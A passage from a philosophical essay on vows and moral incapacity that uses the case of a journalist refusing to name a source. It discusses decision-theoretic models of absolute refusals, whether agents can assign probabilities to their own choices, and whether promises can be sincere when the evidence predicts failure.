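The probability falls quickly but never reaches zero, because exp(λΔ) is finite whenever λ and Δ are, so evidence can still raise it. Three independent clues, each as strong as the police search, would raise a probability of 2 in a billion to about 67%.

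An observer should not rely too heavily on the figure of 2 in a billion, though. It covers only the chance that Ana misjudges her options on the day, and it is right only if he knows how much her word matters to her. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that λΔ is 2, that possibility alone raises the probability of a breach to about 0.12%, more than half a million times higher.

The cost model also implies that a large enough bribe would make Ana likely to talk. Suppose λ is 1 and the gap is 20. If the businessman's bribe is worth 15 units of utility to her, the gap shrinks to 5 and the probability that she talks rises to about 0.7%. If the bribe is worth 25, the probability is about 99.3%. Ana would probably say that this misdescribes her, since she is not holding out for a better offer.

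### An infinite penalty

An obvious way to ensure that no bribe could make up for naming the official is to give that act a utility of minus infinity. This works when Ana is sure what each option will lead to, but fails when she has to plan under uncertainty.

Suppose she can attend the hearing rested and with a lawyer, in which case there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she gives in and names him. Or she can attend alone after two sleepless nights, and the chance is 1 in 10. If a hearing at which she keeps silent is worth 5 to her, then

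E(U | rested) = 0.0001 × (−∞) + 0.9999 × 5 = −∞

E(U | exhausted) = 0.1 × (−∞) + 0.9 × 5 = −∞

She should obviously go rested and with the lawyer, but the two plans have the same score, as does every other plan with any chance of a breach. Few plans are perfectly safe, so the infinite penalty gives her almost no guidance.

Ana could instead give each plan two scores, its chance of a breach and its ordinary expected utility, and look at the second only when plans tie on the first. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering. The rested plan now ranks higher, but Ana would also have to accept any sacrifice for any reduction in the chance of a breach. She would have to give up journalism, for example, if doing so lowered that chance from 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,001.

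Ignoring very small chances does not help much. Suppose Ana ignores any chance of a breach below 0.001. She could then accept a chance of 0.0009 a thousand times, and the probability that she named him at least once would be 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem of this kind in 2006 for moral theories with absolute prohibitions.

Standard decision theory excludes lexical orderings through its continuity axiom. Suppose Ana prefers winning a major prize to an ordinary day, and an ordinary day to naming the official. Continuity requires her to give up the ordinary day for a gamble between winning the prize and naming him, provided the probability of naming him is small enough. Someone with an absolute refusal would reject every such gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* accordingly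 lists absolute moral constraints among the things that expected utility maximisation may struggle to accommodate. In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, however, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of ethical theories that do not judge acts by their consequences alone, though other versions fit less easily.

Deleting the act does not solve the planning problem either. If Ana deletes only the act of naming him, she can still plan to attend the hearing rested or exhausted, and nothing counts against going exhausted. If she also deletes every plan that might end in a breach, she may have no plans left. A finite penalty lets her compare the two plans. If the penalty for a breach is 1,000, the chance of one takes 0.1 off the value of going rested and 100 off the value of going exhausted. Ana therefore has a good reason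 to use a penalty model when she plans around her own weakness, even if she thinks it misdescribes her once she is in court.

### Luther's "cannot"

In 1521 Martin Luther appeared before Emperor Charles V and an assembly of church and state officials and refused to renounce his writings. According to the record reproduced by the website Creature and Creator, he said "I cannot and will not recant anything". (Only some reports include the more famous "Here I stand. I can do no other", and most experts think he never said it.) "Will not" fits the view that recanting was the option Luther ranked last, whereas "cannot" sounds as if it was not one of his options.

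Peter van Inwagen noticed that people often use "can't" as an abbreviation. A loan officer who says he can't approve a loan means that he can't approve it without breaking the bank's guidelines. In *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, Zimmerman (1995) suspects that Luther's "cannot" was similar, and that Luther could have recanted but was quite unwilling to, though he admits he has no proof. His main argument is that an act can be an option for someone who cannot take it seriously as one. He cannot see how drinking six beers right now would be a good thing to do, all things considered, but he could surely drink them. On this reading, Ana could also name the official, so her "I cannot" fits a cost or ranking model.

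Daniel Dennett, in *Elbow Room* (1984), takes more literally Luther's claim that his conscience made it impossible for him to recant. Dennett argues that even if Luther was exaggerating, he was not trying to avoid responsibility. We praise or blame him for his stand although he said he had no alternative. Dennett also says that nobody could induce him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars. He regards this as a fact about what he is like, and does not think it makes him less of an agent.

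Zimmerman disagrees about responsibility. He imagines Connie, a compassionate woman who sees a bleeding child and finds it unthinkable to walk past. If she truly could not have walked past, he argues, her compassion forced her to help. She may be admirable, but she is not responsible for helping, except perhaps in the unusual case where her desire to help was irresistible but its irresistibility played no part in what she did. He cites Mark Twain's boast of being morally superior to George Washington because Washington couldn't tell a lie, while Twain could but didn't. If Zimmerman is right, removing the refused act from Ana's options may also remove her credit for refusing it. But it seems strange to admire Ana less for her silence because bribes don't tempt her.

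### A conclusion that Ana reaches

Williams's distinction between moral and psychological incapacity allows Ana's "cannot" to be literally true. Roman Altshuler explains how in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013). A person takes a psychological incapacity into account before she decides. For example, a man who knows he will be unable to write a paper a month ahead of its deadline does not plan to do so. A moral incapacity is a conclusion that a person reaches by deliberating. Altshuler imagines a constable asking a butler whether his master is at home. The butler is disposed to be honest, but so are many people who would lie for an employer. He finds that he must say yes only when he considers the constable's question.

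Another difference between the two kinds of incapacity is that the man with a phobia of lifts would fail if he tried to take one, whereas Ana will not try to name the official. Her incapacity covers only intentional acts, so she might still reveal his name by signing a document she had not read properly.

Once Ana has reached her conclusion, she can start from it and need not think the matter through again each time the businessman calls. Williams accepts this if she reached the conclusion through earlier deliberation, but he does not require every moral incapacity to result from actual deliberation. The philosopher Craig Taylor described a revolutionary who decides, after deliberating, to shoot a man who betrayed his group, and then finds that he cannot pull the trigger. Williams can still count this as a moral incapacity if the revolutionary could have concluded that he could not shoot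 by deliberating from dispositions he already had. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* defends this use of possible deliberation, but argues that Williams must also allow for people who begin to attempt something morally impossible for them, as the revolutionary seems to.

Williams's account therefore supports a deletion model in which Ana herself removes the option. Naming the official is among her options when she starts deliberating, but not when she finishes. She cannot restore it at will, because in Williams's view a person cannot lose an incapacity at will. People who know her character well can then predict her silence with some of the confidence they have that she will not do something physically impossible, but strangers cannot.

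In *Moral Incapacities*, Van Den Beld (1997) restricts real incapacity to acts so abominable that most people are psychologically unable to do them, and says that these incapacities have nothing to do with deliberation. According to Altshuler, he also points out that Luther asked for God's help, and infers that people's "necessities" are really principles they actively endorse and need help to live by. If so, Ana's refusal belongs in a cost or ranking model, because she could break it and has to keep choosing not to.

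### Desires that do not count

Harry Frankfurt (2005) begins with desires rather than acts. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, he imagines suddenly feeling a desire to kill his beloved son, which horrifies him and which he disowns. In a simple cost model, the desire would count slightly in favour of killing him, and Frankfurt's love for his son would outweigh it. Frankfurt finds this preposterous, because he thinks he has not even a weak reason to kill his son. A person gives a desire she accepts some place in her order of preferences, however low, but gives none to a desire she disowns. If Ana feels a flash of spite towards the official and disowns it, the spite does not make naming him even slightly more attractive.

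However, Frankfurt accepts that a disowned desire can make a person act by sheer force, and he compares its power to that of a tyrant, who has no legitimate authority. Ana's spite could therefore have no weight in her deliberation and still make her blurt out the name. An observer who leaves the spite out of his model of her deliberation should still give some probability to the outburst when he predicts what she will do.

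In earlier essays, Frankfurt discussed acts that a person finds unthinkable. In one example, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and decides to do it. When the moment comes, she cannot, although she still thinks it would be best. Frankfurt calls this constraint volitional necessity. The mother is unwilling to give up the child and unwilling to change that unwillingness, whereas someone with agoraphobia would usually be glad to lose the fear of leaving home. Volitional necessity also supports a deletion model, but the deleted act can be one that the person's own reasoning favoured.

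Frankfurt also thinks we need such limits, because without them our decisions would be arbitrary and our will too empty to be autonomous. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues instead that what we care about can be autonomous without them.

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz keeps the act among the agent's options but bars the agent from acting on some of the reasons for it. An ordinary reason counts for or against an act, while what Raz calls an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. His example is Colin, who has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only on the basis of the boy's interests. Expensive school fees would prevent Colin from giving up his job to write a book. He is free to think about this, but his promise excludes it as a reason for choosing a cheaper school.

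If Ana's promise works like Colin's, she disregards the bribe instead of weighing it. As long as she actually does so, the bribe contributes nothing to Δ, and in the logit rule a bribe worth 25 units leaves the probability at 2 in a billion. The cost model can therefore describe an agent whom no amount of money would make more likely to break her promise. Raz thinks exclusionary reasons differ in scope, so a promise can exclude some considerations and not others. Ana's could exclude money and her own comfort but not a threat to somebody's life.

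### Does everyone have a price?

As Altshuler explains, Williams accepts that a person with a moral incapacity will refuse an ordinary incentive but may yield under torture. This concedes part of the cynic's objection that Ana's "cannot" only means that nobody has offered her enough yet. Gary Watson compares agoraphobics who manage to leave the house when it catches fire. Their escape shows that people can overcome an incapacity in an extreme case, but in Watson's view it does not show that they had only been giving extra weight to the reasons for staying indoors.

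Dennett considers a similar challenge. He would probably not find it impossible to torture an innocent person if evil space pirates would otherwise destroy the world. He thinks this is irrelevant to whether he could do it for a thousand dollars, because the circumstances are so different. His account supports deleting an act from the agent's options within a certain range of circumstances. A strict ranking model fails in the pirate case, because someone who ranked torture below every alternative would let the pirates destroy the world.

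The cynic's claim is easier to test in theory than in practice. In a simple cost model, every increase in the bribe raises the probability that Ana talks. If the gap is 20 and λ is 1, that probability is 2 in a billion without a bribe, and bribes worth 5, 10 and 15 units raise it to about 3 in 10 million, 1 in 22,000 and 0.7% respectively. For someone with a moral incapacity, the size of the bribe should make no difference within the ordinary range. But no observer could distinguish 2 in a billion from 3 in 10 million by watching Ana refuse bribes. The cynic would probably learn more from how she deliberates, such as whether she asks how much the businessman is offering.

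A genuine incapacity can also end. Altshuler describes a man who cannot refuse his beloved anything, even when it means embezzling from an orphanage in his care. A year later he sees her demands as excessive, and his old "cannot" has become an obstacle he is trying to overcome. Zimmerman similarly points out that Connie may be unable now to consider ignoring a child's cries, but able to start hardening herself so that she could ignore them later. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Ana loses her incapacity within a year, and a 10% chance that she then names the official. Even if the probability that she names the official is zero while the incapacity lasts, over the year it is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%.

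### When two refusals conflict

Suppose Ana finds that she can neither name the official nor let a man die when giving the name would save him. One day she has to do one or the other. If we delete both acts from her list of options, the list is empty, but she will still do something, since saying nothing means letting the man die. The ranking model also fails, because she cannot rank each act below the other. Only the cost model gives an answer, by comparing the two costs.

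*Moral incapacity and deliberation* replies that such incapacities hold only "other things being equal", but argues that this condition does not remove their necessity. By analogy, water must boil at 100°C at sea level, even though it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, where the air pressure is lower. Similarly, Ana may be truly unable to name the official in ordinary circumstances but able to do so when a life depends on it.

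The reply works only if the clause has limits. If a large bribe could also make other things unequal, "I cannot, other things being equal" would mean little more than "I won't unless it is worth my while", which is the cost model again. One natural limit is to apply the clause only where another incapacity prevents the agent from keeping the commitment. The man's life would then count as an exception, but no bribe would, because Ana is able to turn down money.

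Even with this limit, the clause does not settle which incapacity gives way. Craig Taylor (1995), in his own *Moral Incapacity*, compares Williams's view with Peter Winch's discussion of Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Captain Vere finds it morally possible, even necessary, to hang a sailor whom he believes innocent before God. Winch would find it impossible, but he thinks that both he and Vere could be right. He suggests that a person who decides such a question learns something about herself rather than what anyone in her position ought to do. If so, an observer who knows both of Ana's commitments may be unable to predict which she would break, and Ana may not know either until she has to choose.

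## Can an agent put a probability on keeping her own vow?

If Ana does not know which of two commitments she would break, she could try to estimate how likely she is to break each one, as the prosecutor does. She knows her own record and how other journalists have behaved in court. Yet some philosophers think that she cannot sensibly give a probability to naming the official while she is deciding whether to name him. Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. The view concerns act credences, which are an agent's credences about which of her own options she will take.

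Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent making a choice does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she does not give them probabilities at all. Both theses apply only to the choice she is making now, and other people can still predict it. Even under the strong thesis, she can have conditional probabilities, such as the probability that she talks if the judge threatens her with jail.

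Levi accepts both theses but rewords the weak one. Ana can be certain that she will either name the official or keep silent, so she can give probability 1 to a statement about her own choice. He therefore requires only that each option be a serious possibility for her, which it can be even at probability zero. With only two options the difference hardly matters, and both versions rest on the thought that if Ana is already certain she will keep silent, she seems to have nothing left to decide.

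### Betting on one's own choice

Levi's argument for the strong thesis depends on measuring credences by bets. Suppose Ana would pay at most €90 for a ticket that pays €200 if it rains, and would sell the ticket for no less than €90. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and decision theorists often treat this as her credence.

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to name the official and prefers to keep silent. A colleague offers her a ticket that pays €100 if she keeps silent.

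1. She now has four options, because she can keep silent or name him, and can do either with or without the ticket.
2. If the ticket costs €60, buying it and keeping silent leaves her €40 better off than keeping silent without it. It is also better than naming him, with or without the ticket.
3. The same is true at any price below €100, and at €100 she breaks even. She would therefore pay up to the full prize, so her betting rate for keeping silent is 1.
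4. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will keep silent.
5. Naming him is then no longer a serious possibility for her, and by the weak thesis it is no longer one of her options.

The argument works for any choice in which the agent prefers one act to another. (If two acts tie for best, she becomes certain that she will do one of them.) The worse acts always drop out, leaving only acts that a rational agent could choose. But a theory of rational choice is supposed to identify which options people should reject, and here there would be none left. Levi avoids this result by denying step 4. He thinks Ana can have act credences without contradiction if she does not use them to set betting rates or calculate expected values, but that they are then useless to her.

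Rabinowicz objects to step 3. Ana would pay €100 for the ticket as part of a package that includes keeping silent, but her credence depends on what she would pay for the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt about keeping silent, €100 is too much, because she could lose the money but not gain anything. He compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate while unsure whether he will change lanes.

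Levi replies that Ana cannot consider the ticket on its own while she is deciding whether to keep silent. If the bet and her silence are both up to her, she chooses them together and has no reason to doubt that she will get the combination she chooses. If her silence is not up to her, she can bet on it as an observer would, but then she is not deliberating. Levi seems to be right about the choice he describes, but this may show only that bets are a bad way to measure Ana's credence, which is what Rabinowicz concludes.

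Wolfgang Spohn, the other main defender of the strong thesis, had already noticed that such bets give odd results. Suppose Ana prefers going to court by train, but would take the bus to gain more than €4. A ticket that costs €10 and pays €15 if she takes the bus would gain her €5, so she buys it and takes the bus. One that costs €4 and pays €6 would gain her only €2, so she declines it. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, so no single betting rate can explain her choices. A ticket that paid Ana for naming the official would be a bribe, and her response would show how much she wants the money.

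Rabinowicz suggests a bet that would give Ana no new motive to keep silent or to talk. She agrees to trade a ticket that pays €100 if she keeps silent, at a fixed price, before she learns whether she will buy or sell it, so she does not know whether silence or talking would pay. Suppose her credence that she will keep silent is 0.95. At a price of €90, buying the ticket would gain her €5 on average and selling it would lose her €5. If she has no idea which side she will be on, and judges the deal by the worse side, she will accept only a price of €95, which matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never this ignorant of what the other party wants, so nobody could rely on the test in practice.

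### Do act credences do any work?

Spohn's other, simpler argument is that an agent has no use for probabilities of her own acts. When Ana compares naming the official with keeping silent, she considers how good or bad the results of each would be and how likely they are if she does it. She then picks the act she likes best, however likely she is to do it.

Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have probabilities conditional on her acts without having probabilities for the acts themselves, much as Hájek proposed that probabilities can be conditional on events with probability zero. This would let evidential decision theory accommodate Spohn's view, even though the ratio formula gives no probabilities conditional on an act that has no probability itself.

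Rabinowicz also thinks Spohn has shown at most that act credences are unnecessary, not that Ana should get rid of them. Suppose last month she had good evidence and put the probability that she would name the official at 2%. When she starts deliberating, she still has that evidence and remembers what she concluded from it. She may even find the number useful, because she can spend less time on options that are both unattractive and improbable.

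Act credences, the probabilities an agent gives to her own possible acts, also help to explain why people sometimes keep changing their minds. In a well-known example, Death is waiting for a man in one of two places and is good at predicting where people go. As the man becomes inclined to flee to one place, he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, which gives him a reason to choose the other. Once he leans towards the other place, the same thing happens again. Spohn answered that Rabinowicz was describing the process of deliberating, which decision theory was never meant to describe.

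This answer works less well for an example by Andy Egan, which Joyce discusses in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009). You have a chance to shoot a king whose death would make things better. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty percent of people in your position have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, so 70% of those who have it shoot, compared with 10% of those who do not.

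If you consider only the 30%, shooting is worth (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 10) = 4, so it looks like the better choice. But shooters are more likely than other people to have the lesion:

P(lesion | shoot) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.75

If you become convinced that you will shoot, the value of shooting falls to (0.25 × 10) − (0.75 × 10) = −5. If this convinces you not to shoot, the probability of the lesion falls to 0.125 and the value of shooting rises to 7.5. Joyce argues that agents should not act on such a calculation until they have included all the available evidence about what their acts would cause, and here that includes evidence about what they are likely to do. The calculation settles only when the probability of the lesion is one half and the two acts have equal value.

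Such cases are rare, but Ana could face a milder one. If she notices after two sleepless nights that she is inclined to name the official, this may be a sign that she is too tired to control what she says. Naming him could then do more damage than she had assumed, because she might also give away other secrets.

Joyce had earlier given a more general reason for keeping act credences, which *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) examines in detail. To see her silence as under her control, Ana must believe that she will keep silent if she decides to and will not if she decides otherwise, so Joyce thinks she needs beliefs about her own decisions. These beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. As Ana weighs her reasons, she becomes more confident that she will decide on silence, and when she is certain of it, she has decided. She can therefore legitimately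 ignore her earlier evidence about what she was likely to do, because whichever belief she settles on will turn out to be justified.

Joyce nevertheless agrees with Levi that "I am likely to name him, so I should" is always bad reasoning. "Always" may be too strong. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives the hypothetical example of Bob, a rebel who likes to do the opposite of what people predict, so a prediction seems to give him a reason to act. Liu and Price consider the similar case of a person who does something to prove her own earlier prediction right. They think her reason is that she made the prediction, not the probability itself.

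Hájek thinks the burden of proof is on those who deny that an agent can assign probabilities to her own options. People who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. He also thinks people can obviously compare the probabilities of their own options. A diner who is still choosing can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine and then port, and that either is more likely than drinking a shot of petrol. Someone torn between two job offers may reasonably think she has become more likely to accept one of them when its salary goes up by $10,000.

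Hájek also points out that the strong thesis rules out credences about more than the agent's own acts. If Ana is sure that the official will go to prison if and only if she names him, the two events must have the same probability for her. On the strong thesis, she therefore cannot have a credence that he will go to prison until she has decided what to do. Or suppose Ana reads an anonymous file about a journalist under pressure, estimates a 5% chance that the journalist will talk, and then discovers that the file is about her. The thesis implies that her estimate must disappear at that moment, which would be odd. Hájek concludes that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating, and he suggests many theoretical roles that these credences could play.

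### Finding out by deciding

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a version of the strong thesis without relying on bets. They start from what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks Ana whether she believes that it is raining now, she answers this question about her own mind by looking out of the window. If someone asks whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she instead searches her memory for evidence about herself.

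The philosopher Richard Moran, on whom Liu and Price draw, thinks the same is true of action. When somebody asks Ana what she is going to do, she normally answers by considering what to do, and so learns her intention by forming it. Liu and Price illustrate this with the owner of a guest house who asks a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question with a decision and the second with a forecast. If the owner instead asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order it *today*, he can only hear the second question as a repetition of the first.

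On this view, deliberation crowds out only credences based on evidence about oneself. Ana can still know what she will do, because she can decide. This helps to answer Hájek's question of why Ana should be unable to give a probability when the prosecutor, who knows less about her, can give one. Liu and Price answer that she can find out what she will do by deciding, which he cannot do, and that while she is deciding she cannot rely on evidence about herself as he does.

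Liu and Price are not worried that the agent's credence disappears for a while. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch, which she spends the afternoon thinking about. During that time it would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, and she has no new figure yet. Anyone who needs time to think will have such gaps. Marple could remember the 75%, and Ana could carry a phone that predicts her choices while she deliberates. Liu and Price think whether to call these numbers the agent's credences is largely a matter of terminology.

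They explain Joyce's quarrel with Levi in the same way. Joyce counts an intention, as it forms, as a kind of belief and Levi does not, but both think Ana's deliberation is not bound by earlier evidence about what she will do. This explanation is convincing for ordinary choices, but less so for Egan's example, because there Joyce wants the agent to treat her own inclination as evidence about her brain. It also leaves a real disagreement with Hájek and Rabinowicz, who see no reason for Ana to stop relying on her earlier estimate just because she has begun to deliberate.

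Vavova complains in *Deliberation and prediction* that examples about wine and dinner are too easy, because a diner who decides on red wine will have no trouble ordering it. People who decide to stop smoking or to train for a marathon often fail. If a runner who often gives up training thinks of whether she will keep training as a lottery, like the draw for marathon places, she treats something that is up to her as if it were not, and may cause her own failure.

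The opposite mistake is to treat something difficult as if it were easy. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try without support, or in the most stressful month of the year. Vavova therefore thinks deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. Ana should use her record to judge how hard it will be to keep silent and what help she needs, but she should not treat her record as settling what she will do.

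Vavova sketches two ways this might affect Ana's credence. If Ana's record suggests a 30% chance of failure, she might accept that figure as the objective chance and still have a lower credence that she will fail, because whether she fails is up to her. Vavova admits that this violates the Principal Principle. Alternatively, Ana might keep her credence at 30% but be less sure of that figure than she would be of the odds in a lottery. The second idea seems safer, because almost everyone who has broken a vow could have justified a lower credence in the first way, and those most likely to fail have the most to gain from doing so.

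### Three moments in the life of a vow

When Ana is making the vow, later reconsidering it, or planning around it without reconsidering it, she may want to know how likely she is to name the official. The table shows which probabilities she can assign to naming him under each position.

| Position | Making the vow | Reconsidering it | Planning around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levi | one probability if she vows, another if she does not | none that she can use in deciding | a probability for each plan |
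| Spohn, in his later work | the same | none | the same |
| Rabinowicz | an overall probability as well | her earlier probability, revised as her inclinations change | an overall probability as well |
| Joyce | a probability based on evidence | one that follows her own leaning and can depart from her record | a probability based on evidence |
| Hájek | a probability based on evidence | the same | the same |
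| Liu and Price | a forecast of her later choice | no forecast, only what she has decided so far | a forecast of her later choice |
| Vavova | her record, perhaps discounted or held less firmly | the same | her record, as a guide to the help she needs |

When Ana makes the vow, naming the official is still a future act, and Rabinowicz quotes Levi as saying that people can predict their own later choices just as they predict other people's. But the choice she is making now is whether to vow, and this affects what she will do later. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that she will name him if she vows and a 20% chance if she does not. If she also gave an overall probability of 5%, the three figures would together imply a probability that she will make the vow:

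P(vow) = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.02) ≈ 0.83

Under the strong thesis, she cannot assign this number while she is still deciding whether to vow, so she cannot assign the 5% either. She has only the two conditional probabilities. Once she has vowed, she can assign 2%.

The positions differ most when Ana reconsiders. Suppose a court order arrives a year later, and she asks herself again whether to name him. Rabinowicz and Hájek would let her start with a 2% probability of naming him and raise it to, say, 10% as she comes to take the judge's arguments seriously. So would Joyce, but he would expect the probability to reach 0 or 1 when she makes up her mind. If her editor asks her halfway through whether she is going to talk, Liu and Price would expect her to say that she hasn't decided. Levi would say that she isn't really reconsidering if she is absolutely certain throughout that she will keep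 silent, because naming him must at least be a serious possibility.

There is far less disagreement about cases where Ana plans around her vow. If she is deciding whether to go to the hearing rested or exhausted, she is choosing how to attend, not whether to talk, so even Levi would let her put a probability on giving in under each plan.

It would be hard to plan without predicting one's own choices. Rabinowicz describes a game in which a player can stop at once and receive 9, or continue in the hope of receiving 10. If both players continue, he chooses again at the end, and gets 10 for choosing well and nothing for choosing badly. Even if he is sure the other player will continue, he should continue only if he is more than 90% confident that he will choose well at the end.

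Liu and Price quote Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the measurement of credence by bets, as saying that a person can treat her own future action as an intellectual problem, and ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", only by dissociating her future self. To make such a prediction, Ana has to think about the woman in the courtroom almost as if she were somebody else. If she begins to wonder whether that woman would be so wrong to talk, she has moved from planning to reconsidering her vow.

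While Ana is only planning, the weak thesis lets her give probability zero to naming the official, because that is not one of the options she is choosing among. The philosopher Frederic Schick would disagree if she expects to face the choice later, since he extends the weak thesis to future options. Her zero could also rest on a reason that suits a vow particularly well. As Rabinowicz notes, a person can believe she will not do something because she believes she will not deliberate about it, while accepting that she might do it if she did. Ana's zero would then require her to be certain that she will never reopen the question, and a court order is the kind of event that makes people reopen questions. If there is a 3% chance that she will, and a 40% chance that she then decides to talk, the probability that she names him this way is 0.03 × 0.4, or 1.2%.

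## Can a vow be sincere when the evidence says it may fail?

Ana could put her chance of naming the official at 1 or 2%, but many people make vows that are far more likely to fail. Suppose her colleague Ben, who smokes, promises his wife Clara that he will never smoke again. He throws away his cigarettes and means what he says. He has also read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often as many as eight to ten, before they gave up for good. If nine attempts were typical and each were equally likely to succeed, the chance for any one of them would be 1 in 9, or about 11%. (The real chance would probably be lower, because this count leaves out smokers who never managed to stop.)

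*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić, 2012) argues that Ben, a smoker who has decided to stop, faces a problem whether or not he believes that he will never smoke again. If he believes it, he seems to ignore the evidence. He has no unusual willpower, so he has no reason to think that he differs from other smokers, and a doctor who knew everything he knows would expect him to relapse. But if he doesn't believe it, he can't sincerely tell Clara that he won't smoke again. He could honestly say that he has decided to stop and will probably fail, but she would doubt that he was serious.

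The same puzzle arises when a couple who know the divorce rates promise to stay together for life. Suppose that, on the evidence, their marriage has a 66% chance of lasting. Success is then more likely than failure, but Marušić thinks the chance is still too low for them simply to believe that the marriage will last. Similarly, if a friend's train had a 66% chance of arriving on time, nobody could sincerely say outright that it would.

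The puzzle depends on two assumptions. The first is that people should not believe something when they have evidence that it is probably false. The second is that a promise is sincere only if the promisor believes she will keep it. Marušić supports the second by pointing out that "I promise to stop" and "I will stop, I promise" make the same promise. "I will stop" is an assertion, and people can sincerely assert only what they believe.

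### Believing against the evidence

Marušić rejects the first assumption but keeps the second. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), he argues that when an act is up to us, our practical reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe we will do it. Practical reasons are considerations that make an act worth doing, such as Ben's health and Clara's wishes.

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Marušić explains that a person can either decide what she will do, based on practical reasons, or predict it, based on evidence. Since it is up to Ben whether he smokes, he should decide, and his belief that he will stop can rest on that decision. If he consulted the statistics to find out whether he would smoke, he would be treating his own conduct as something that happens to him. Marušić compares this to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, the denial of one's own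 freedom.

This goes further than the idea that people normally learn what they will do by deciding. Marušić thinks evidence of likely failure prevents Ben from knowing in this way that he will stop. Similarly, someone who has done a long calculation correctly no longer knows the answer if she learns that she often makes mistakes in such calculations. But Marušić thinks Ben's belief can still be rational.

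Marušić tells Marshall that people who ignored their chances of success would be "stupid". In his view, Ben should treat the statistics as evidence of how difficult stopping will be, and consider whether it is worth the effort and how to prepare.

Marušić objects mainly that following the evidence would rule out too many promises and decisions. People promise to look after their parents in old age and decide to learn Chinese, despite excellent evidence that they may fail. The rule also gives no guidance to someone who has already made such a promise. A groom who should not have promised lifelong fidelity need not then seek a divorce, just as a person who should not have entered a minefield may still do best to stay where she is.

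Vavova doubts that Marušić can separate difficulty from likelihood. If "difficult" means "likely to fail", Ben has to make the prediction Marušić wants him to avoid. If it means "requiring effort", it doesn't tell him enough. Moving a heavy dresser takes effort, but a person may be sure she can do it. A gambler who knows only that giving up will be hard might decide to keep meeting his friends at the casino and try harder. To see why he should stay away, he needs to recognise that he would probably fail.

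Marušić accepts that people planning precautions sometimes have to look at themselves as an observer would. But once the gambler has paid to have casinos ban him, he has better evidence that he will stop. Vavova worries that he then no longer believes against the evidence, and has only arrived less directly at the belief it supports.

The remaining cases for Marušić are people who have taken every useful precaution and still face poor odds, and their confidence is hard to defend. Suppose Ben is one of them and must choose between a cheap life insurance policy that becomes void if he smokes and a more expensive one that stays valid. He would be reckless to buy the cheap policy on the grounds that he has decided to quit.

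### Promising to try

Ben could instead promise Clara only that he will try not to smoke. Marušić thinks such a promise is either as hard to keep as the original or too weak to be worth making. If trying means not smoking even when he badly wants a cigarette, Ben is likely to fail at that too. If he can smoke whenever he badly wants to and still count as trying, he has promised almost nothing.

Marušić gives the example of a woman whose partner is going to war and who wonders whether to promise to wait for him. If she promises to wait unless he dies, she has to resist temptations that people in her position often don't resist. She could instead promise to wait unless she meets someone else, but then she would not be committing herself enough.

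He also thinks "I promise to try to be faithful" can be deceptive. It makes sense to promise only to try to meet a friend at two o'clock if your train may be late, because you can't control the delay. But being faithful is up to the person who promises it, so "try" makes a choice sound like something that circumstances could prevent.

D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, defend promising only to try, because it warns the other person to make alternative plans. A friend with an unreliable car should promise only to try to collect you from the station. Marušić could agree, since a car can break down whatever its owner decides, but some of D'Cruz and Kalef's other cases involve only the will. A piano teacher demands that his student promise to practise for three hours a day until a recital. She can reasonably promise to try instead, because her willpower is limited and she may have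 a chemistry exam to revise for. A child at confession may be wholly committed to honesty and still promise only to try never to lie again, because she knows that few people manage it.

D'Cruz and Kalef admit that some promises to try are evasive. For example, a car dealer who has taken a deposit is being evasive if he promises only to "try" to keep the car until Monday, because keeping it takes no great effort. They also accept that a person who breaks her word can too easily say that she did her best, because it is hard to know whether she did. This is a serious drawback for Ben. A single cigarette would plainly break his promise never to smoke, but if he had only promised to try, he could smoke one and tell Clara, and himself, that he was still trying.

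### Using better evidence than the group's failure rate

Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, holds that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic. But she thinks people often have evidence that they will succeed where they or many others have failed, and that they may promise in those cases. D'Cruz and Kalef similarly suggest that the woman whose partner is going to war may know something about their relationship that she could not easily explain to an outsider. She might also have a plan that differs from those that usually fail.

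The group's failure rate is then only a starting point. Suppose two-thirds of people who promise to wait break their promise. Half of those who keep it had made a particular kind of plan beforehand, compared with one in ten of those who break it. For someone who has made such a plan,

P(keeps promise | plan) = (1/3 × 0.5) / (1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

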